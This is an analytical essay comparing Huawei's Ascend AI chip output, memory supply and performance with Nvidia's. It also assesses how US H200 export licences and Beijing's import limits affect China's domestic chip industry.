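The Institute for Progress's range of 62,000 to 160,000 chips looks small because its unit is Nvidia's B300, a far more powerful chip than the Ascend 950. By Epoch AI's figures, a B300 does 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations per second as an Ascend 950. On that basis, the range equals about 420,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 950s.

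Patel and colleagues' and Epoch AI's total chip estimates for 2026 differ by a factor of five or more, but they nearly agree on how many chips Chinese-made HBM can supply. Epoch AI expects HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker, to go into 240,000 Ascends, while Patel and colleagues expected enough for 250,000 to 300,000. Almost all of the other 1.26 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate use either foreign HBM or a slower kind of memory that Patel and colleagues considered unsuitable for leading models.

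### Foreign dies and foreign memory

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that dismantles electronics, examined several samples of the Ascend 910C and found TSMC dies and an older generation of South Korean HBM, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). A few samples can't establish how many other 910Cs contain the same parts, but the supply figures suggest that most could.

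Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that the wafers Huawei bought through its front company, Sophgo, were worth roughly $500 million.

TSMC's dies would have been enough for every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly the one-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. Together, these chips contain between 2 million and 2.2 million dies. If a fifth of all packages failed, Huawei used at most about 2.8 million dies.

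McGuire suspects that something like this happened, and that SMIC made few 910Bs and 910Cs or none. Patel and colleagues disagree. They expected SMIC to produce dies for about a million 910Cs and half a million 910Bs in 2025, more than Huawei had memory for. Shipments would look the same in either case, so they can't show who is right. The Ascend 950 will be better evidence, since Huawei designed it for SMIC's process. If Huawei ships 750,000 950PRs in 2026, as it reportedly plans, SMIC will have made at least 1.5 million good dies for that chip alone.

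Huawei obtained its foreign memory more openly. The December 2024 controls gave suppliers four weeks to comply in full. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks to China in those four weeks, out of 11.4 million it supplied in all. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

Epoch AI estimates what was left of this stockpile at the start of 2026:

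- Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
- It built about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which took 6.1 million stacks, or 7.6 million including those lost in failed packages.
- The remaining 2.8 million stacks were enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, after packaging losses.

Epoch AI raises the last figure to 430,000 because it thinks smuggled memory met part of Huawei's needs in 2025, which preserved some of the stockpile. It estimates the amount smuggled from unusually high revenue at two Asian distributors of Samsung memory, converting revenue to memory at $15 a gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues had reported in September 2025 that the same distributors' revenue was back to normal, though they thought smuggling might continue by other routes.

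Epoch AI expects Huawei's memory stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei will then have to rely on Chinese and smuggled memory, so its output in 2025 and 2026 is a poor guide to how many chips it can make afterwards.

### From 1.5 million Ascends to 880,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI builds its estimate for 2026 from the memory available for each kind of chip. The table converts those chips into H100-equivalents.

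| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100s per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile | 430,000 | 0.8 | 344,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | | 884,000 |

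Epoch AI puts Huawei's total output at 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips as Huawei, and they would be nearly seven times as powerful on average. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent even at the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei.

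Two other calculations give similar results. The Institute for Progress's figure of 6.89 million B300s for the United States also comes to about 23 million H100-equivalents when converted at the B300's 4-bit speed, and its range for Huawei comes to roughly 210,000 to 550,000. The Wire China cites an Epoch AI estimate that Huawei made 6 percent of the AI chips sold worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, or half that after adjusting for their lower computing power.

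More than 40% of the computing power in the table depends on foreign memory. Without it, Huawei would produce about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and three-quarters of that would come from 950PRs, whose slow memory limits the tasks they do well. The 950DTs with Chinese HBM would provide only 121,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.5% of Nvidia's output.

Huawei may not make even those 240,000 chips. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in late November no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping what it called its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. If none of the 950DTs with Chinese HBM appeared in 2026, Huawei would make 1.26 million Ascends instead of 1.5 million, and their total computing power would be 3.3 percent of Nvidia's.

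However, a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites also said Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. A company's target is weak evidence of its eventual output, but this one came from people who could see Huawei's actual supplies.

### If the official figure was four times too low

Suppose Kessler's figure of 200,000 meant all the Ascend chips Huawei could finish in 2025, and the true number was 800,000. McGuire assumed 800,000 when he estimated Huawei's 2025 computing power at about 5 percent of Nvidia's. With 200,000 chips, that figure would be a little over 1 percent. Huawei would be far behind Nvidia in either case, and would still be far behind if the error were considerably larger. McGuire forecasts that Huawei will fall to 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 even if it makes 2 million chips.

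The claim that Chinese companies are short of chips is probably still right too, because evidence that doesn't depend on production models supports it. Buyers were still queuing for Ascends late in 2026, when Huawei was making far more than 200,000 a year.

Other conclusions depend more on the production estimate. A shipment of 100,000 H200s has more than 60 percent of the computing power of 200,000 910Cs, but only about 16 percent of the computing power of 800,000. An official who used Kessler's figure of 200,000 would have overstated how much a licence added to China's own production.

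Underestimating output in 2025 would make China look weak that year and would also exaggerate its growth in 2026. A rise from 200,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026 would be more than sevenfold, suggesting that China is about to catch up. If the 2025 figure is 800,000, output less than doubles, and much of the increase comes from the 950PR, for which Huawei accepted slower memory.

With the higher starting point, the White House's reported expectation of "a few million" 910Cs in 2026 requires less extraordinary growth, but China would still not have enough HBM. Two million 910Cs contain 16 million stacks, and Huawei would need about 20 million to allow for failed packages. China's entire stockpile of foreign HBM was 13 million stacks, and Huawei had used most of its share by the end of 2025. An estimate based only on SMIC's die production could, however, reach a few million. Patel and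 colleagues, for example, calculated 5 million without the HBM limit. Officials may have relied on such an estimate, though none has said so.

### Other Chinese designers and the shortage of late 2026

Besides Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu, Biren, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX also design AI chips in China. Cambricon set a target of 500,000 AI chips for 2026. A source told Reuters that Iluvatar had doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to 100,000 chips, partly by supplying chips it had set aside for its own use (Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026)).

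Adding every company's target to Huawei's would overstate the total, because many of these designers compete for the same SMIC wafers and memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the computing power that Chinese designers produce. At that share, the whole industry would make around 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, still less than 5 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as smaller companies take more of it.

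By the autumn of 2026 the memory shortage was raising chip prices. Reuters reported in September that Huawei had raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). The older 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. Reuters' sources said Chinese chipmakers were buying HBM through unofficial channels at several times the price that buyers elsewhere paid. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Cambricon's next sales figures fell short of expectations as chip supplies tightened.

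The queues are better evidence than higher prices that Chinese factories cannot meet demand, because higher costs alone could explain the prices. In late November Kok and colleagues quoted Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, who said that SMIC was running at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei had admitted in September that its supply could not keep up.

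If the 98 percent figure covers all of SMIC, it doesn't show how busy the company's most advanced lines are, because SMIC also makes large numbers of older, simpler chips. Even if those lines were full, dies might not have become the main constraint. SMIC could be making more Ascend dies than Huawei has memory for, as Patel and colleagues thought it was in 2025.

### The best case for faster growth

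SMIC could make many more dies. Patel and colleagues expected its advanced capacity to reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2027 and called that forecast conservative. SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors on its advanced lines and could use that capacity for Ascend AI chips instead. Other Chinese phone makers can still order their processors from TSMC, so China would not run out of phones.

Huawei is also equipping its own factories. Patel and colleagues report that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, after buying almost none two years earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, these factories could produce more than SMIC's comparable lines once they are fully running. US controls have not stopped the purchases, partly because Japan and the Netherlands often adopt American restrictions months later or not at all. In June 2026, Feith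 told senators that China was still buying enormous volumes of equipment from both countries.

None of this helps much without memory, so the optimistic case depends above all on CXMT. Patel and colleagues expected the company to process about 300,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. According to the SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses, it was using only about 5,000 of them for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis expects that number to reach 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. CXMT can add some of this capacity by converting lines that make ordinary memory, once it has the right tools.

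CXMT has also become better at making HBM. In August 2026 The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200. Popa, relaying a Reuters report from late October, writes that CXMT planned to begin limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of its HBM3E chips worked, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix, and in tests CXMT's chips performed more like the previous generation. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's yield, it would get nearly three times as much usable memory from the same wafers.

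*CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang, 2026) points out that the worldwide memory shortage has given CXMT the money to expand. The shortage may also slow the company's switch to HBM. While ordinary memory sells at very high prices, CXMT gives up an easy profit on every wafer it moves to HBM at a yield of 20 to 30 percent. Beijing may have to push the company to switch.

Huawei has also brought forward its next AI chips. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. McGuire based his comparison on Huawei's earlier plan, which had the 960 arriving in the last quarter of 2027. Buyers would get a stronger chip sooner, but Huawei still needs dies from SMIC and a supply of HBM to build it in large numbers.

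Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than in 2026, because growth in CXMT's output would first have to replace the foreign stockpile and the chips that use slower memory. That would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies supplied, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

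For 2030, Epoch AI made the deliberately generous assumption that Chinese companies would process 2 million memory wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million in some forecasts, and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Under that assumption, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. Nvidia's output would be about seven times as large even if it stopped growing in 2028.

The same 12 to 18 million would be 14 to 20 times what Huawei makes in 2026. An official deciding on a licence in 2030 would need to know whether Chinese companies could still use more chips than that, which a comparison with Nvidia does not show. McGuire expects Chinese demand to keep exceeding supply. He may be right, but his production forecasts stop in 2027, when Chinese HBM will still be scarce.

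## How Chinese AI chips perform

Counting Huawei's output in H100-equivalents assumes that every chip delivers the speed on its specification sheet. On paper, Huawei is far behind Nvidia when single chips are compared, but not when whole systems are. Nvidia's B300 has almost seven times the processing power of Huawei's Ascend 950, but Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 older Ascends, beats Nvidia's NVL72 system on paper. On real workloads, Ascends run models reasonably well but are much weaker at training them.

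### Single chips

The table gives each chip's TPP and memory bandwidth. The Huawei chips' bandwidths and both B300 figures come from Epoch AI.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8.0 |
| Ascend 910C | about 12,700 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1.6 |
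| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4.0 |

The 950PR has more than three times the H20's TPP but less than half its bandwidth, so it should process prompts faster and generate answers more slowly. The 950DT, which Huawei did not plan to release until the end of 2026, only matches the H20's bandwidth, although Trump called the H20 obsolete in August 2025.

The Ascend 950's TPP is 37 percent lower than the 910C's, mainly because Huawei switched to smaller dies. Their combined area is 40 percent smaller, so Huawei gets slightly more processing power from each square millimetre than before. The 950 can also run newer models faster than the 910C, which has no built-in support for the 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats that many developers now use. DeepSeek has had to convert its 8-bit models to a different format to run them on the 910C.

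Some of the 950s that Huawei sells fall short of the specifications in the table. *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a card with a 950PR that reaches 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 6,240. According to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, SemiAnalysis, 2026), only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet Huawei's target, so the company sells the rest in lower-grade versions. If all 750,000 of the 950PRs planned for 2026 were like the one in this card, they would add about 296,000 H100-equivalents to Huawei's output instead of 379,000.

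Huawei's 950DT is also worse value than Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 would offer 3.4 times as much processing power per dollar and the same memory bandwidth. But by September 2026 Huawei was quoting about $37,000 for the 950DT, which means the B300 offers more than six times the processing power per dollar and almost twice the bandwidth. Chinese companies pay Huawei's price because they cannot legally buy a B300.

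### The roadmaps to 2028

Both companies announce their chips years in advance. The table gives speeds on 4-bit numbers in petaflops (1 petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second), using Epoch AI's figures and estimates.

| Period | Huawei's best chip | Petaflops | Nvidia's best chip | Petaflops | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Ascend 950 | 2 | B300 | 13.5 | 6.75 times |
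| 2027, on Huawei's old schedule | Ascend 950 | 2 | Rubin | 35 | 17.5 times |
| 2027, on Huawei's new schedule | Ascend 960DT | 4 | Rubin | 35 | 8.75 times |
| Most of 2028 | Ascend 960 | 4 | Rubin Ultra | about 38 | 9.5 times |
| End of 2028 | Ascend 970 | 8 | Rubin Ultra or Feynman | 38 or more | at least 4.75 times |

McGuire's forecast of a seventeen-fold gap matches Epoch AI's figures. The forecast was based on Huawei's old schedule, which had the Ascend 960 arriving at the end of 2027. The new schedule would halve the gap if the chip arrives on time and performs as promised. Peddie cautions that some of the numbers Huawei announced in September are not yet backed by a datasheet.

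Huawei has published figures for a whole Ascend 960 system. According to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), the system's 4,096 chips deliver 8,000 petaflops on 8-bit numbers. That is 1.95 petaflops per chip, or a TPP of about 15,600, so Huawei would roughly match the H200's processing power in 2027.

Huawei's plan to double the performance of its Ascend chips twice by 2028 requires much more silicon per chip. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the Ascend 960 on the same process as the 950, and the 970 on one that fits only 20 percent more transistors into the same area. If performance rises in line with the number of transistors, a 970 with four times the 950's performance needs 3.3 times its die area, or about 2,700 square millimetres. SMIC would get far fewer of these chips from each wafer, so the computing power from each wafer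 would rise by only about a fifth.

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack logic dies on top of each other in its Ascend chips from 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to do the same in 2028 with its Feynman GPUs, on a much denser TSMC process.

### CloudMatrix 384 and NVL72

Until its chips improve, Huawei is linking more of them together, so that the 910Cs in a CloudMatrix work as one large machine. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, estimate that a 910C has about a third of the performance of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. CloudMatrix has 5.3 times as many chips as Nvidia's Blackwell-based NVL72 system, so its total performance is well above NVL72's.

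| Measure | CloudMatrix 384 relative to NVL72 |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 5.3 times |
| Processing power on 16-bit numbers | almost 2 times |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 times |
| Electricity use | 4.1 times |

The design has advantages for the many current models that are "mixtures of experts". These models are made up of many sub-networks, or experts, only a few of which process each token (a word or part of a word). When a company spreads the experts over hundreds of chips, each chip stores and reads fewer of them, so the weakness of the individual chip matters less.

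A CloudMatrix also needs more equipment than an NVL72. It fills 16 racks, four of which hold only switches, and uses 6,912 optical transceivers to carry data between chips. An NVL72 fits into one rack and connects its chips with copper. Nvidia announced an optical system of 256 chips in 2022, but Patel and colleagues report that it never put the system into production because it was too expensive, unreliable and power-hungry. Huawei accepted those drawbacks because it had no stronger chip to use.

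High electricity use is the easiest of these drawbacks for China to bear. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that 42 CloudMatrix systems draw about 23 megawatts, or 550 kilowatts each. Patel and colleagues conclude that China is short of silicon rather than power. But CloudMatrix also uses a lot of silicon, as Moolenaar pointed out in the H200 letter published by the House Select Committee on China.

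The White House reportedly found that CloudMatrix performed as well as NVL72. That is correct for 16-bit numbers, at least on paper, where CloudMatrix delivers 300 petaflops. It would not hold for 4-bit numbers, because CloudMatrix's chips have no built-in support for that format, while 72 B300s can reach 972 petaflops with it.

Even where CloudMatrix wins, the result is weak evidence of China's total computing power, because connecting 384 chips makes them more useful for some tasks without adding to the number of chips. In September 2026 Huawei said that customers had deployed more than 1,000 systems built from 910Cs. A thousand systems, each with the full 384 chips and counted as two NVL72s, would equal 144,000 Blackwells. By McGuire's figures, Nvidia made about 3.6 million Blackwells in 2025 alone, 25 times as many. CloudMatrix is also poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do, because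 the 910C contains dies made by TSMC.

Huawei's newer design connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI explains that, at that size, Huawei can no longer give every chip a full-speed connection to every other. Data moving between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested, so performance depends on how well the software keeps heavy traffic local. Huawei has not published the bandwidth figures outsiders would need to judge how serious the problem is.

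### Running models on Ascend chips

In the best-known test of an Ascend chip in use, DeepSeek found that the 910C performed 60 percent as well as an H100. McGuire cites this result as evidence about training, but DeepSeek measured inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*. The 910C has about 95 percent of the H100's memory bandwidth, so neither its bandwidth nor its TPP explains a result as low as 60 percent. Software probably accounts for much of the remaining gap, since DeepSeek thought hand-written code could improve the score.

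Huawei's CANN software, like Nvidia's CUDA, turns a developer's model into instructions for the chip. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) describes how AMD engineers used software changes to make DeepSeek's V4 model run more than 100 times faster on the same AMD chip in under a month. An early test may therefore reflect the state of the software at the time more than the chip itself.

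CANN has improved since DeepSeek's test. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only CUDA could run them properly on the first day. When V4 came out in April 2026, Shan and colleagues found that CANN could also run it properly on the first day, while AMD's software had trouble. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that several other Chinese chipmakers also supported V4 on its release day. By October, Shan and Patel were calling Huawei's software and tools "already mature".

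This conflicts with Epoch AI's view, but the two views may apply to different users. DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Ascend in mind, and its engineers have written their own low-level code for the chips. Most companies can't do that, so they depend on what Huawei and other developers provide. Huawei counted 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips in September, according to AsiaOne, while Sacks put the number of AI developers in China at several hundred thousand.

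DeepSeek released the strongest evidence for Huawei's chips on 1 December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Ascend 950s were already serving substantial user traffic for V4.1 Flash. Over a two-hour period, the median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token, and answers then arrived at about 138 tokens per second, much faster than anyone can read.

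The wait is less impressive than it first appears, because the chips had to read only about 2,800 new tokens per request. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens, but the system had already processed and stored 97.2 percent of them, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng. DeepSeek estimated that each card earned about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a card costing 250,000 yuan would earn back its price in about three months of full use, before electricity and other costs. This may help explain why buyers accept Huawei's prices.

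DeepSeek did not say how many Ascends it was using or what share of its traffic they carried, and it gave no matching figures for Nvidia chips. But it published the code, which also runs on Blackwell, so anyone with access to both kinds of chip can run the same work on each and compare the results. SemiAnalysis also has an open benchmark for comparing chips. In June it said it had results for Huawei and planned to publish a comparison with the H200 and B200.

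For now, the most useful comparison is Cunningham's model, which estimates that a B300 in one of Nvidia's large systems runs inference roughly three times as fast as Huawei's 950DT. This is plausible because the B300 has twice the memory bandwidth and almost seven times the processing power, and inference depends on both. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly gave investors a similar ratio in July, saying that 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham thinks 16,000 Ascends could plausibly have handled all of DeepSeek's inference at the time.

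### Training models on Ascend chips

For inference, companies can run a model as many separate copies, so a failed chip interrupts only some users. In training, thousands of chips work on one model and must keep exchanging results, so a single slow machine can hold up all the others. Training also depends more on processing power, where Huawei is weakest. Cunningham estimates that a B300 trains eight to ten times as fast as a 910C or 950DT. An H200 should help a Chinese company more with training than with inference, because it has twice the 950DT's TPP but only 20 percent more bandwidth.

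DeepSeek has had trouble training models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI reports that it tried to train its planned R2 model on them but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. It went back to Nvidia chips. Reuters reported that DeepSeek's later V4 model was trained partly on Ascends, but Huawei did not say which part of the training they were used for. Cunningham finds no proof that they were used for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. They may have been used for later stages, in which the model spends much of its time generating practice answers. That work resembles inference and suits Huawei's chips better.

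The best evidence that Chinese chips can handle pre-training comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham checked whether this was possible. A standard approximation for the number of operations in a training run is:

training operations = 6 × parameters active for each token × training tokens

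LongCat uses about 48 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, so its training took about 10²⁵ operations. Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800, which suggests they were Ascend 910Bs or something similar. At 16 bits, a 910B can perform about 400 trillion operations per second. A cluster of 50,000 would finish the training in 33 days if the chips achieved 30 percent of that speed, as Huawei reported for one of its own training runs, and the cluster made progress 58 percent of the time.

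Meituan's claim is credible, but outsiders cannot confirm it. They can test LongCat's performance, which independent benchmarks place well below that of the leading models, but they can't tell from the model which chips trained it or how often the cluster failed. Meituan has also not published how long the run took. If the chips were 910Bs, TSMC may have made many of the dies. LongCat would then show that Chinese chip designs and software are good enough to train a large model, but not that SMIC can supply the chips.

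Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3, a stronger model from the Chinese company Moonshot, required about 2.4 times as many operations to train as LongCat. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do that training in about 49 days, or from 33 to 146 days depending on how well the cluster worked. The same number of B300s could in theory finish in five days. The final run may be a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model, because researchers first test designs and data on smaller versions. To build a model like K3 mainly on Ascends, a Chinese lab would need 50,000 to 100,000 of them for much of a year. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to use Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

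## Whether American sales slow China's own chip industry

Chinese labs still prefer Nvidia chips for training, and supporters of the H200 licences hope that selling the labs more of these chips will hold Huawei back. Huawei would then earn less money, get less practice serving demanding customers and attract fewer programmers to Ascend. Over several years, Huawei and its suppliers would grow more slowly than if BIS refused every licence.

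American sales can slow China's chip industry only if the Chinese government lets companies buy American chips and those purchases reduce orders for Chinese ones. Chinese chip production must also be limited by demand rather than by shortages of equipment or memory. In 2026 Beijing let in few H200s, and Chinese chipmakers had more orders than they could fill. American sales could still slow the industry in later years, or keep Chinese engineers using Nvidia's software.

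### Beijing's limits on the H20 and H200

Nvidia sold no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in July 2025, according to Fortune (2025), but thought it might sell up to $5 billion worth in the next one. By late August Chinese officials were pressuring Nvidia and asking whether its compliance with US export controls discriminated against Chinese customers. By late October Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20s, about 1 percent of the $5 billion maximum, according to a summary of its quarterly filing by Game Industry Library (2025).

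China at first seemed likely to reject the H200 too. When BIS eased its policy in January 2026, Roy's Bloomberg bulletin on the change, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026), also mentioned Sacks's remark that China was "rejecting" the chip. Two weeks later Beijing gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s, and other companies joined a queue, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). DeepSeek also received permission, but officials were still working out the conditions, and Huang said Nvidia had received no orders (Engadget's *DeepSeek reportedly gets China's approval to buy NVIDIA's H200 AI chips*).

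China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve every H200 purchase separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In July The Information reported that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials were telling companies to use H200s for training and to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

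Several large companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each by November. If "several" means five to eight, 50,000 to 80,000 chips reached the mainland this way, at most a fifth of what Beijing had approved in January. Intermediaries brought in small additional quantities. Regulators also told companies they could use H200s in Hong Kong, which lies outside the mainland's customs border. Business Standard (2026) notes that Hong Kong has too little power and data-centre space to run many of them.

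Chinese companies wanted the chips despite their government's reluctance. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting. That is roughly $110,000 per chip, including its share of the server, while Nvidia charges about $25,000 for the chip alone. Sacks's word "rejecting" describes Beijing's policy in late 2025 fairly well, but not the attitude of Chinese buyers. By the summer of 2026, Beijing was rationing the chips.

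### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

Reuters' sources reported roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. *$5.4 Billion In Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) Chips Sit Idle In Hong Kong* (Prior, 2026) understates the gap. At Prior's price of $27,000 per chip, the stock would be worth $16.2 billion.

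The most likely explanation is that Nvidia still owns most of the chips. In August the Financial Times reported that Nvidia held about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. A company records revenue when a customer takes control of the goods, so chips that Nvidia had moved to Hong Kong but not yet sold would not appear in its sales.

The numbers roughly fit, which makes the explanation plausible. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that H200 shipments to Chinese customers came to less than 1 percent of the company's $89 billion in data-centre revenue. At $25,000 each, that is fewer than 36,000 chips. The following quarter's $2.4 billion would cover another 96,000, so Chinese companies had bought at most about 130,000 by late October. If 50,000 to 80,000 of those were on the mainland, another 50,000 to 80,000 could have been in Hong Kong. Adding Nvidia's 500,000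 gives a total of 550,000 to 580,000. For that total to hold, Nvidia would have needed to replace whatever it sold from its August stock.

Nvidia's inventory is also large enough to include the unsold chips. The company reported $32 billion of inventory in August, which Kress attributed to preparations for its new Vera Rubin systems. Companies usually value inventory at cost, not at the selling price. If an H200 costs $10,000 to make, half a million of them would account for only $5 billion of the total.

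The stock also seems slightly larger than BIS had approved as of May. The May records show a usual limit of 75,000 H200s per Chinese company, but the Financial Times put the allowance at up to 100,000, so BIS may have raised the limit over the summer. Nvidia did not answer Reuters' questions about the stock, and no source has said who owns it.

Who owns the H200s in Hong Kong matters to the argument about Huawei. If Alibaba had already paid for the chips but couldn't import them, Nvidia would have taken money that might have gone to Huawei. If the chips are unsold, Alibaba still has the money and Huawei has lost no sales to them.

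### Why Beijing holds the chips back

McGuire read China's refusal of the H20 as bargaining for a better chip, and thought it far less likely that Chinese officials had overestimated how many chips their own factories could make. *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes Trump's April 2025 restriction on the H20 as an important bargaining chip in the tariff dispute.

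Bargaining explains Beijing's treatment of the H20 better than its treatment of the H200, because Beijing held back most of the H200s even after Trump approved them. Chinese officials may have hoped to get Blackwell chips next, but the United States tightened its rules in November 2026.

Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, thinks Beijing is willing to wait. Prior quotes him as saying that China "does not view short-term advantages as decisive" and is confident that it can replace American chips in the medium term. This would explain why Beijing leaves good chips in a warehouse while Chinese companies are short of computing power, though not why it let any in.

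Beijing's pattern of approvals looks most like infant-industry protection, in which a government limits foreign competition until its own producers can compete. Beijing allowed H200s for training, where Ascends are weakest, and reserved inference for Chinese processors, which already do it reasonably well. Business Standard reports that Beijing wanted most of the H200s kept off the mainland to support domestic chipmakers. Elmgren's explanation is compatible with this one, since a government has little reason to protect an industry it expects to fail.

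A large order for a weaker Nvidia product may be a better test. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. Tom's Hardware had reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. Because the cards are weaker than the H200, they would presumably compete with Huawei's Ascend chips mainly for inference work. If Beijing lets them all in, it is doing little to protect Huawei.

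BIS can license H200 sales to any mix of buyers, but China's planning agency then allows the chip in mainly where Huawei has no adequate alternative.

### Market shares and lost orders

Huang puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market before the controls at about 95 percent and has told investors that it later fell to zero. Kok and colleagues quote an estimate by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that Nvidia still had 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025. Timing probably explains part of the difference, because Nvidia could sell the H20 without a licence until April of that year. Nvidia's share was no longer zero by the quarter that ended in October 2026, when the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China.

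On either account, Chinese chipmakers gained a lot of market share after the controls began. But market share is a poor measure of how much business Huawei loses to American companies. Suppose Huawei and Nvidia each sell 800,000 chips in China one year, and Nvidia sells none the next. Huawei's share would rise from 50 to 100 percent even if it sold as many chips as before. To know whether Nvidia takes business from Huawei, an official has to know whether Huawei could have supplied Nvidia's customers.

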